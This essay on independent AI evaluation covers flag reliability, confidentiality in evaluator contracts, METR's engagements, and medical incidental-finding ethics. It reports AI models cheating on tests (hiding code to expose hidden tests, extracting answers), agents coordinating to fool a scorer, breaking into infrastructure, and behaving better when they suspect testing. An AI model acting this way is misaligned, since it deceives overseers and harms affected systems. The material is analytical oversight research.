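The rule depends on guesses about severity, and a nervous evaluator could grade everything a 3. It also uses OpenAI's level 4, which depends on the model's intentions, and the incidents of 2026 showed how hard those are to establish. If harm is under way, the evaluator should grade what the model did and assess its intentions later.

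### How likely is the finding to be real?

The positive predictive value of a check is the probability that a finding it flags is real. It depends on the prior (the share of all cases that are real), the detection rate (the share of real cases that the check flags), and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake).

Positive predictive value = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

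Suppose an evaluator screens 20,000 logs for a dangerous ability, and 400 of them (2%) show it. The check detects 90% of these, or 360, but also flags 5% of the 19,600 harmless logs, or 980. Although the check is fairly good, only 360 of the 1,340 flagged logs, or about 27%, show the ability, because harmless logs are so much more common.

A second, independent check with the same rates then examines the 1,340 flagged logs. It flags 324 of the 360 real ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. A log that both checks flag has about an 87% chance of being real.

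The improvement depends on the two checks being independent. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, it flags 490 harmless logs, and the figure is only about 40%. If it makes the same decisions as the first, the figure stays at 27%. Two programmers who both mistake textbook biology for secret knowledge amount to little more than one check, and so do two runs of the same AI reviewer. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a biologist's reading and a repeat of the test, would be better.

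The prior probability that a finding is real also makes a large difference, as it does in medicine, where scans of healthy people produce false alarms. A check with the rates above, applied to the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, would have flagged about 7,000 harmless runs along with five or six of the six real break-ins. Evaluators rarely know these rates for unexpected findings, and OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be less precise for rare behaviours. The calculation still helps evaluators avoid treating one alarming flag as proof.

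The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real problem as a false alarm. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes done this with flags on training environments, which left flawed environments in use for too long. It is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Evaluators could do the same by asking for a written reason and a second person's agreement.

### Warning privately and claiming publicly

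A flag with a 27% chance of being real can justify a private warning if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. That requires a true warning to do at least 2.7 times as much good as a false one would do harm. A false warning might take a developer's biologists a day of reading, while a true one might prevent the release of a dangerous product.

A mistaken public claim does far more harm. It may hurt the developer, draw attention to a dangerous idea and make people less willing to believe the next warning, and the evaluator cannot take it back completely. Even at 87%, about one claim in eight would be false.

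Readers also tend to miss the qualifications in a published finding. METR (2025) reports that many people took its research on how long a task AI can complete to apply to all tasks, although it had tested only software tasks that a computer could score. For its next surprising result, METR put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle of the main graph, expecting that many people would see nothing else. In a private warning, evaluators can write "we have seen this once and do not understand it", because the warning goes to a few specialists who can ask questions.

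But a developer that receives dozens of false private warnings will start to ignore them. The evaluator can reduce this risk by stating in each warning what it has checked and how confident it is.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the measurement that failed

In June 2026, METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon before the model's release. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR was mainly testing what the model could do rather than how it behaved, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

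METR then had to decide how to count those attempts, and the choice changed the result enormously.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Each method has a problem. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer to begin with, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

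When METR tested an earlier model, GPT-5.4, human reviewers removed successes that came from cheating, which cut its estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. METR could still give a usable number. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it published all the estimates and wrote that it considered none of them a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research.

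Publishing the range was the right decision. A reader who saw only 11.3 hours would not have known how much that figure depended on one scoring rule. The conclusion about danger relied partly on the developer's own scores, so it was weaker than one based on direct measurement.

METR also treated the cheating as a finding about the model, and reported that the model had concealed misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed such incidents and shared them, reasoning that OpenAI would probably catch more worrying tendencies as well. That inference seems rather generous, because catching a model that cheats openly is limited evidence that a company could catch one that hides it well. METR itself warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

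Twelve days after METR published, agents in an OpenAI hacking test began using an unsanctioned message board to work out how to fool the test's automatic scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in that test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. With hindsight, the cheating that spoiled METR's measurement was also a warning about what such models might do if they could reach more systems. Evaluators who find that a model has cheated should correct the score and also report the cheating to the people responsible for containing the model.

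### Models that suspect a test

Repeating a test works best if the model behaves the same way each time, but a model that suspects it is being evaluated may behave better than it otherwise would or hide what it can do.

In one set of tests by Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 had information that high scores might lead to restrictions on it. It still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test. GPT-5.6 Sol voiced such suspicions far less often, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It might have been worse at recognising tests, or better at hiding that it recognised them. In different tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored more often than GPT-5.5 did.

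Some experiments suggest that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the environment looks fake.

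A failed repeat is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. In the worked example, a log flagged once has a 27% chance of containing a real finding, and this falls to about 4% if a second check finds nothing. But suppose the second check is a repeat of the test, and the model suspects it is being tested and behaves well in half of the cases that the check would otherwise have caught. The detection rate then drops from 90% to 45%, and if the repeat finds nothing, the chance that the finding is real falls only to about 18%. That is still high enough to justify telling the developer about a severe danger.

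More realistic tests may help. OpenAI found very little reasoning about grading when it had GPT-5.6 Sol continue real conversations and coding sessions recorded with earlier models. An outside evaluator rarely has such records and would have to ask the developer to repeat the test. The developer would then be checking a finding about its own product, so the evaluator should ask for the full transcripts as well as the result.

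## What evaluation agreements let an evaluator report

If the nonprofit's programmers decide that the pages of biology might be real, what they may do next depends on the agreement they signed. Few such agreements are public. The appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is the most useful source, because it reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outside testers. METR has also described the terms of several of its engagements. Much less is known about what Irregular, Apollo Research or SecureBio have signed, and METR is prominent enough that it may get better terms than they do.

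OpenAI calls its excerpts illustrative. They probably come from more than one contract, because they name the parties differently (a "Supplier" in one place, a "Receiving Party" in another). A given evaluator may have signed only some of those contracts.

### What the evaluator must keep secret

Under the excerpted terms, confidential information includes anything about OpenAI's business or technology that evaluators gain access to during the work, anything they produce during it, and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". It also includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public. Evaluators promise to use this information only to perform their services for OpenAI and "not to disclose it to others".

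If the nonprofit had signed those terms, the pages of biology would be confidential because they came from an unreleased model. The programmers could tell OpenAI about them, although nothing in the excerpts would require them to. They could not show the pages to an outside biologist without permission, or warn another developer whose model may have the same ability. It is slightly doubtful whether they could even run the prompt again, because they could use confidential information only for the services OpenAI hired them to perform, which did not include biology. If a journalist asked why they were keeping quiet, they could not quote the clause that prevented them from speaking.

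Warning a government is also difficult. One excerpt permits disclosures "required by law or court order" if the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That would cover a subpoena, but not a worried programmer's call to a government institute, unless some law overrides the contract.

The confidentiality terms exclude information that is already public, or that the evaluator already had or lawfully got elsewhere. In one excerpt, confidentiality also ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, but that is little help if the model is due out next week.

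A more useful exception in the same excerpt lets evaluators publish noncommercial research on the public version of a model without OpenAI's approval. Similarly, METR wrote that it could freely publish any part of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that depended only on information now public.

The programmers could therefore wait for the launch, buy access as customers and try to get the same pages again. But they could not warn anyone until the danger had reached customers, and the public version might refuse the request. What the unreleased version wrote could stay confidential even after the launch, because OpenAI's definition of a non-public model includes "versions and snapshots".

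### The subject and the dates

OpenAI describes most outside testing as open-ended, with evaluators using their own methods to assess a particular frontier capability. Other assignments are more restrictive. When OpenAI asks biologists to try a model on their own scenarios, it collects their views through surveys, so an expert who notices odd behaviour needs the survey to include a place to report it.

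METR's review of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, had an even narrower scope. OpenAI had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could do with it, and METR reviewed the method. METR's recommendations were in scope only if they concerned additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR notes that an earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about mitigations. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine.

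METR still mentioned a risk outside its assignment. It wrote in a footnote that OpenAI had not asked whether the model would be dangerous if used by someone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrained the model and released it for others to use. METR presented this as a limit of the review and made no claim about how likely it was. Most evaluators could do at least this much without breaching confidentiality, since they can list unanswered questions without revealing secrets.

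For the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July 2026. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

OpenAI already knew of serious events outside those dates. It had said at the Black Hat security conference in early August that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and had compromised OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. By 19 July the agents had administrator permissions on one cluster of machines. Wijk and colleagues did not have the transcripts from the infrastructure attack, so they could not check whether the agents had used those permissions to alter the records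 under investigation.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own 37-page account covered the period before the attack and the days after it. The investigators did not see that account before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. The public therefore had only OpenAI's account of events outside the agreed period.

A month before the report appeared, METR had proposed that outside researchers conducting this kind of investigation should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

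The investigation at OpenAI was narrow by METR's own standard. Over six days on site, the investigators got about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice when the data turned out to be incomplete and they showed why they needed more access.

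Anthropic's agreement with METR in September 2026 was broader. METR was to investigate the four break-ins by Claude models, but it could also read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and Anthropic permitted its employees to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, and any extension required mutual agreement. Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but under the agreement Anthropic could still decline to extend the term.

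The extra transcripts are important for finding dangers outside an evaluator's mandate. The fourth break-in, for instance, was in files outside the set that Anthropic first searched. If an agreement limits evaluators to files about a known incident, they can explain that incident but will rarely discover another.

### Approval

An evaluator also needs to know who can change the public report. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, evaluators must submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit it to those grounds, so evaluators depend partly on OpenAI choosing not to withhold approval for other reasons.

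METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential material and leave the safety conclusions alone, and the review led to no changes in conclusions or tone. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

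The deletions that METR has described were fairly small. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what was missing from an earlier report, apparently the one on GPT-5. The list included details of a checklist METR had used to assess OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had given the company. Sato thought none of it affected the conclusions.

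In the gpt-oss review, METR made one material change at OpenAI's request. It deleted a passage that pointed out differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. The passage gave some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to a recommendation that it publish clear criteria for calling a model dangerous. METR thought this was the one urgent recommendation the company had only partly addressed. METR disclosed the change in a footnote, but under a stricter reading of OpenAI's confidentiality terms, it might have needed permission for the footnote too.

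For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report and, as a courtesy, sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on the draft, but no approval clause allowed them to veto the report.

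However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information. If METR had found something alarming at a company, that company could have left before anyone outside knew it had taken part. There is no sign that this happened, but the arrangement was designed so that the public would not find out if it did.

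The table compares these engagements.

| METR's work | Subject | Company's control over the public report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss | One model, or OpenAI's method of testing it | OpenAI's approval needed |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Risks from AI agents used inside four companies | No approval, but each company could redact its own information or leave silently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Mainly what the model could do | OpenAI's approval needed |
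| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Seven questions about a period OpenAI set | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Anthropic's four break-ins, agreed September 2026 | The break-ins, with access to transcripts from other periods | Not stated in Anthropic's summary of the terms |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | How much AI speeds up the company's own research | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say that it had |

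The terms did not improve steadily. METR published a report that OpenAI had no right to approve, then a month later agreed to give OpenAI that right over the GPT-5.6 Sol report.

### What a redaction statement tells a reader

Several of METR's reports in 2026 open with a redaction summary statement, a sentence or two on whether the company removed anything important. In the Hugging Face report, METR states that OpenAI redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where noted. METR negotiated the right to publish such a statement and, for the Hugging Face report, to describe the scope and terms of the work.

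These rights are valuable. Without the description of its scope, readers might have thought the Hugging Face report covered everything the agents did that summer. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and the investigators marked where they had paraphrased the agents' reasoning because of this limit.

A clean statement does not show how much the company removed, and it depends on the evaluator's judgement of what is important. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR called this judgement subjective and acknowledged leaving out some interesting supporting details without noting each one. The statement also covers only redactions. The Hugging Face investigators separately disclosed that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of parts of their report after feedback from OpenAI.

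The words "important to our conclusions" are a serious weakness when a finding falls outside the evaluator's mandate. Suppose the nonprofit's report on software skills includes a paragraph on the biology pages, and the developer removes it. The conclusions about software do not depend on that paragraph, so the nonprofit could truthfully state that the developer removed nothing important to its conclusions, and readers would not suspect that a warning was missing. In a better statement, the nonprofit would also disclose whether the developer had removed any serious safety concern, whatever the subject of the report.

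An evaluator's statement can be very informative even when it has to disclose that evidence was redacted. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It begins by disclosing that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

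Because METR had been free to say that something was missing, the chair of a British parliamentary committee was able to write to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company a week later and refused to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

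An evaluator who has read both the private and public versions of a document can also tell readers whether the public one is misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, the central estimate was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

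Evaluators do not always assess whether a developer's omissions are justified. For part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave out certain non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers of an externally reviewed document should check whether the review covered what the developer left out.

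### Why developers want confidentiality

Developers have good reasons for many of these restrictions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show evaluators more than it can show the public and have them publish their reasoned conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious and recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary.

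METR agrees with part of this. It thinks it is valuable that developers can share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and very reasonable that they check reports for accidental leaks. Confidentiality probably gives evaluators more access. A company that expected METR to publish its training methods would not share them, and the evaluators would again be limited to sending questions to a public product.

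Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is harder to judge. It wanted to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. Keeping such information secret protects the public if faster development is dangerous, but it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed, because both would lead to the same redactions.

None of these reasons justifies hiding the existence of a danger. A programmer can report that a model produced what looks like expert help with a biological weapon without revealing how the company trained it or what the pages contained. The contracts would be easier to defend if they distinguished the existence of a finding from its details. OpenAI's published definition does not, because it treats everything an unreleased model writes, and everything the evaluator derives from it, as confidential.

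### Payment, free access and the end of the agreement

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money, free use of its models or both, and says that this never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of models. It used roughly $400,000 of credits in its six days on the Hugging Face investigation.

METR is funded mainly by donations, which it does not accept from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could still pay its staff, whereas a contractor that relied on developers' fees might not be able to.

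METR depends on developers for access. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists as published between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. An evaluator can test a released model without the developer's help but needs that help to test an unreleased one, and a warning can do the most good before release.

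OpenAI's published excerpts do not include a clause on ending the agreement, so it is unclear whether a developer can cancel an evaluation partway through, and whether the evaluator could then still pursue or report what it had already found. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, companies had the right to leave silently, which settled part of this question in their favour.

### Will evaluators who need access keep quiet?

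In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss those supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

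Gyges also objected to METR's social ties with the industry. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argued that, under the standards that apply to accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

Anthropic's own criteria for independence are that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet the METR team that started work in October, six people according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools. This is operational dependence in a fairly literal sense, though it is hard to see how the team could do the job otherwise.

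METR has been unusually open about how its reliance on good relationships with companies affects its work. It wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report* that this reliance affected the project's design and smaller judgements. It challenged redactions only when they seemed quite important, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped criticism of a company on the grounds that the evidence was not solid and the point had little bearing on the main assessment. In the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

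METR responds that it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures, and that imperfect access is a step towards something better. It has also told readers that they could not rely on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation for accountability, and that the *Frontier Risk Report* pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

METR's later publications support it to some extent. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in a document that OpenAI had to approve, and it told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence in the November assessment. An evaluator too afraid of losing access would have done neither. So the claim that METR keeps quiet about the main subject of a report looks too strong.

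Findings outside an evaluator's mandate are more exposed to the pressure. At first, such a finding is usually not solidly defensible, because nobody has checked it properly, and it is not relevant to the core assessment. METR left out unflattering claims on these two grounds. The rule is sensible for gossip about a company's culture, but if applied to an unverified sign of a dangerous capability, it would remove the kind of warning the public might most want. METR has not said that it would leave out such a warning, and probably would not, but another evaluator under the same pressure could do so without feeling dishonest.

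Evaluators' own confidentiality rules also forbid informal reporting. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and warns them that even confirming they lack access to a model can reveal something. Apollo Research restricts sensitive information to as few people as practical. These rules are sound precautions against leaks, but a worried employee cannot hint at a danger to a friend at another company without breaking them, so the formal agreement has to provide a way to report it.

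### A clause on unexpected findings

OpenAI's published excerpts contain nothing on unexpected findings. The full contracts might, and so might other developers' contracts, but no such clause is public. A short one could read:

> If the Evaluator finds a capability, behaviour or fault that could cause serious harm, it may keep the evidence, check it, and show it to a specialist from an agreed list, whatever the subject of the evaluation. It will tell the Developer's named safety contact within 24 hours, and the contact will reply within 72 hours. If serious harm is happening or about to happen, the Evaluator may give the people at risk and an agreed public authority the facts they need, without the Developer's approval. The Developer may remove dangerous details and trade secrets from a public report, but not the fact of the finding or the Evaluator's view of how serious it is. The Developer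 will not end the agreement or withdraw access because of a report made in good faith. These rights continue after the agreement ends.

The opening sentence addresses doubt about whether evaluators may use confidential information outside the contracted service. It permits checking but does not require evaluators to search for problems in fields they know nothing about. Agreeing on the specialists in advance saves time, because the developer can vet a biologist, for example, before there is anything to show them. "Serious" needs a definition, and OpenAI's existing severity grades for misbehaviour and capabilities would be a reasonable start.

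The safety contact should be someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch. The deadlines in the draft are guesses, but they fit the nonprofit's situation. If the programmers find the pages a week before release and both sides use all the time allowed, three days remain. If the contact does not reply, the evaluator should be able to go to a second named person, preferably a member of the developer's board.

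Developers are more likely to resist the exception for urgent harm than any other part of the draft. They may worry that an overcautious evaluator will report ordinary textbook material to the authorities. The draft limits the exception to serious harm that is happening or imminent, and lets the evaluator share only the facts people need to protect themselves. For example, an evaluator whose test had attacked a real company could tell that company the dates and affected systems without waiting for the model's developer to approve the wording. The biology pages would not yet qualify, because nobody has established that they are dangerous and the developer can still postpone the release.

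The draft replaces the developer's right to approve publication with a right to redact on stated grounds. A time limit would help too. The evaluator could publish if the developer has not asked for a redaction within, say, 30 days. An independent expert acceptable to both sides could settle disputes about particular passages. The dangerous details might need to stay secret for much longer, but a company should not be able to delay a report indefinitely by never finishing its review.

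The promise not to retaliate gives an evaluator only limited protection. A contract can stop a developer from cutting off an evaluator halfway through a test, but it can hardly make the company hire the same evaluator for its next model. The developer could agree that if it does not renew the contract within a year of a serious report, it will give written reasons and let the evaluator publish them. That would make it harder to punish an evaluator quietly, though the company could still claim that it had found a cheaper one.

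Developers would spend time on false alarms under such a clause, and some might give less access to an evaluator who asked for the clause or choose one who did not. The second risk is larger, since a small nonprofit has little bargaining power. METR had a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advise it on negotiating the *Frontier Risk Report* agreements, and it still had to accept silent withdrawal.

Evaluators would do better to ask for the clause together. They already cooperate on standards for conducting and reporting evaluations, and METR's *Careers* names two that METR contributed to, STREAM and AEF-1. If a common standard included a clause on unexpected findings, a developer could not avoid it simply by choosing a different evaluator. Developers could also offer the clause. In August, OpenAI promised clearer notification and escalation processes, which it could write into its next contracts.

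## What medicine decided about findings nobody was looking for

Medical researchers faced the nonprofit's problem long before anyone tested AI models. *Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research* (Miller, Mello and Joffe, 2008) starts with a scientist studying depression who scans a healthy volunteer's brain and notices a shape that could be a tumour. The volunteer is not the scientist's patient, and nobody has promised to look for disease. Research scans usually show less anatomical detail than clinical ones. The scientist may be a psychologist who cannot read scans for signs of illness, but may also be the only person who has seen the shape.

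Two real cases in *Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), by the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, show how differently an unexpected medical finding can turn out. In the first, a researcher noticed a mass on a medical student's brain scan, taken for a memory study. The student went straight to hospital and believes the treatment saved her life. In the second, a woman collapsed during a marathon, and doctors examining her happened to find a small brain tumour. She and her physician decided to watch it, and she had been doing so anxiously for almost ten years, though the tumour might never affect her health.

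### Plan, check, then decide

*Managing Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research* (Wolf, Lawrenz and colleagues, 2008) provides the most detailed framework. It defines an incidental finding as one that researchers discover during a study, that is outside the study's aims, and that may matter to a participant's health or reproductive choices. Many later papers use this definition.

Most of the work in their scheme comes before the first scan. Researchers write down what they might come across and what they will do about it. An ethics board reviews the plan, and participants read about it in the consent form. Researchers also arrange for a specialist who can respond quickly, and put the cost in the study's budget.

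A team member who notices something odd tells the lead researcher, who checks that the scan belongs to the right person and that the machine worked properly. A specialist then looks at the scan without learning the participant's name. The specialist only confirms that the scan shows something suspicious that is likely to matter, and does not make a diagnosis. The lead researcher then decides whether to tell the participant.

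That decision depends on the likely balance of benefit and burden for the participant. Researchers must offer to disclose a condition that is likely to be life-threatening, or one that is grave and treatable, such as an aneurysm. They may disclose a serious but untreatable risk, such as a gene variant that makes Alzheimer's disease more likely, if the participant would probably want to know. They should not disclose findings that are trivial or whose importance can't be established. An unusually sized amygdala, a small structure in the brain, belongs in this last group because telling the participant would only cause worry.

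The Presidential Commission also distinguished findings that researchers can anticipate from those they cannot. A finding is anticipatable if people already know that the test sometimes produces it, so a tumour on a brain scan is anticipatable even if it surprises the researcher who sees it. Researchers should have a specific plan for anticipatable findings and a general process for assessing the rest, with experts to consult. The Commission calls something a "secondary finding" if a practitioner deliberately looks for it in addition to the main target.

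### Why a researcher owes the volunteer anything

Some scholars think researchers have no such duty. *A Systematic Review of the Management of Incidental Findings in Genomic Research* lists their reasons: researchers are not the volunteers' doctors, follow-up is expensive, and reporting findings may encourage volunteers to mistake a study for medical care. Wolf and colleagues also worry about that mistake, but they think it makes silence dangerous, because a volunteer who hears nothing after a brain scan may conclude that their brain is healthy.

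Miller and colleagues argue that researchers owe volunteers more than the consent form promises, and that this duty would remain even if the form explicitly disclaimed responsibility for incidental findings. They compare the researcher to a plumber who notices signs of termites while repairing a pipe in a basement. The contract covers only the pipe, but the plumber should mention the termites because the owner has allowed the plumber into a private part of the house and probably cannot recognise the problem.

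Richardson and Belsky (2004), in *The Ancillary-Care Responsibilities of Medical Researchers*, had already argued that researchers owe participants less than doctors owe patients, but more than the study's protocol requires. Richardson later compared the researcher's position to that of someone who borrows a friend's car and takes on some responsibility for looking after it. Similarly, volunteers who let researchers collect their private medical information entrust them with responding properly to what they learn.

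*Incidental Findings and Ancillary-Care Obligations* (Richardson, 2008) explains the two tests for this "partial entrustment" in more detail. The first, scope, limits the duty to what researchers learn through procedures that needed the participant's permission. The duty would not cover a suspicious mole that a researcher noticed while walking a participant down the hall, although a general duty to rescue might.

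The second test is the strength of the participant's claim to help. This depends on how much they would benefit, whether they could get help elsewhere, how close and long their relationship with the researchers is, and whether the researchers owe them gratitude. The claim is weaker if helping would burden the research. In Benin, researchers testing a product to prevent infection discovered that a participant had an ectopic pregnancy and needed urgent surgery, which was not available at the trial site. They paid for her to have it elsewhere. The finding was clearly within the scope of their duty, but Richardson doubts that they were obliged to pay, because of the cost to the study.

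### The dispute over a duty to look

Wolf and colleagues, Richardson and the Presidential Commission all hold that, in research, a duty to report what one sees does not imply a duty to look carefully. Many researchers lack the training, their scans are often unsuitable for diagnosis, and searching would take money and time from the study. Richardson adds that searching for more findings intrudes further on the participant's privacy. Graham, Hallowell and Savulescu (2021), in *A Just Standard*, also oppose a general duty to look, on grounds of fairness in what researchers owe participants.

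But researchers should not deliberately avoid seeing things. Richardson would let them use software that hides the rest of the abdomen so that they can concentrate on the colon, but not if they installed it solely to escape responsibility for any tumours nearby.

Clinical geneticists went further. In 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics asked laboratories that sequenced patients' genes to check 56 of them for dangerous variants, whatever the original reason for the test. Critics objected that patients had a right not to know. *Biobanking and risk assessment* notes that this right also appears in the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention. In 2014, the college agreed that patients could opt out.

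The list grew to 81 genes in the version published in April 2023, according to *Secondary findings in hereditary cancer genes after germline genetic testing*. The college chooses genes whose dangerous variants usually cause a recognisable disease that doctors can do something about. It describes the list as a minimum, and its recommendations are voluntary. The European Society of Human Genetics and its Canadian counterpart still oppose routine searching, according to *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions*.

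Even a short list of genes produces a fair number of findings. *ACMG-Recommended Actionable Secondary Findings from 1600 Clinical Exomes* reports that a search of the 81 genes in 1,600 people in Turkey found a previously reported variant in 86 people (5.4%). In a much smaller study, *Clinical whole-exome sequencing results impact medical management*, two of the 56 patients who chose to receive secondary findings had one. In one case, the main test had found nothing and changed little in the child's care, but the secondary finding led to an earlier diagnosis for a relative.

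### How often the alarm is real

Estimates of the share of brain scans that show something unexpected range from under 3% to over half, mostly because researchers count different things. In 2009, Morris and colleagues pooled 16 studies of 19,559 people and found tumours or other abnormal growths in 0.7% and other incidental findings in 2.0%. *Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging* repeats these figures. In 2018, O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed earlier reviews and estimated 22%, with an interval of 14% to 31%.

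*Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* (Gibson, Paul and colleagues, 2018) covers only findings likely to threaten a person's life, quality of life or major body functions, which appeared in 1.4% of brain scans. *Age, Motion, Medical, and Psychiatric Associations With Incidental Findings in Brain MRI* (Tobe, Tu and colleagues, 2024) covers almost all findings. In that study of 4,072 people, 54.9% of the adults had some finding, but only 7.1% needed a referral.

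These figures show how often scans find something suspicious, but not how often it turns out to be serious. The best evidence on that comes from UK Biobank, a long-running health study of 500,000 people. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of checking scans from the first 1,000 people to have their brain, heart and body scanned. In one, the radiographers who operated the scanners flagged anything worrying they happened to notice, and a radiologist checked it. In the other, radiologists examined every scan. The researchers then followed up the people with a possibly serious finding for about six months.

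| | Radiographer flags, radiologist checks | Radiologist examines every scan |
|---|---|---|
| People with a possibly serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Final diagnosis serious | 5 | 21 |
| Final diagnosis not serious, or still uncertain | 13 | 158 |
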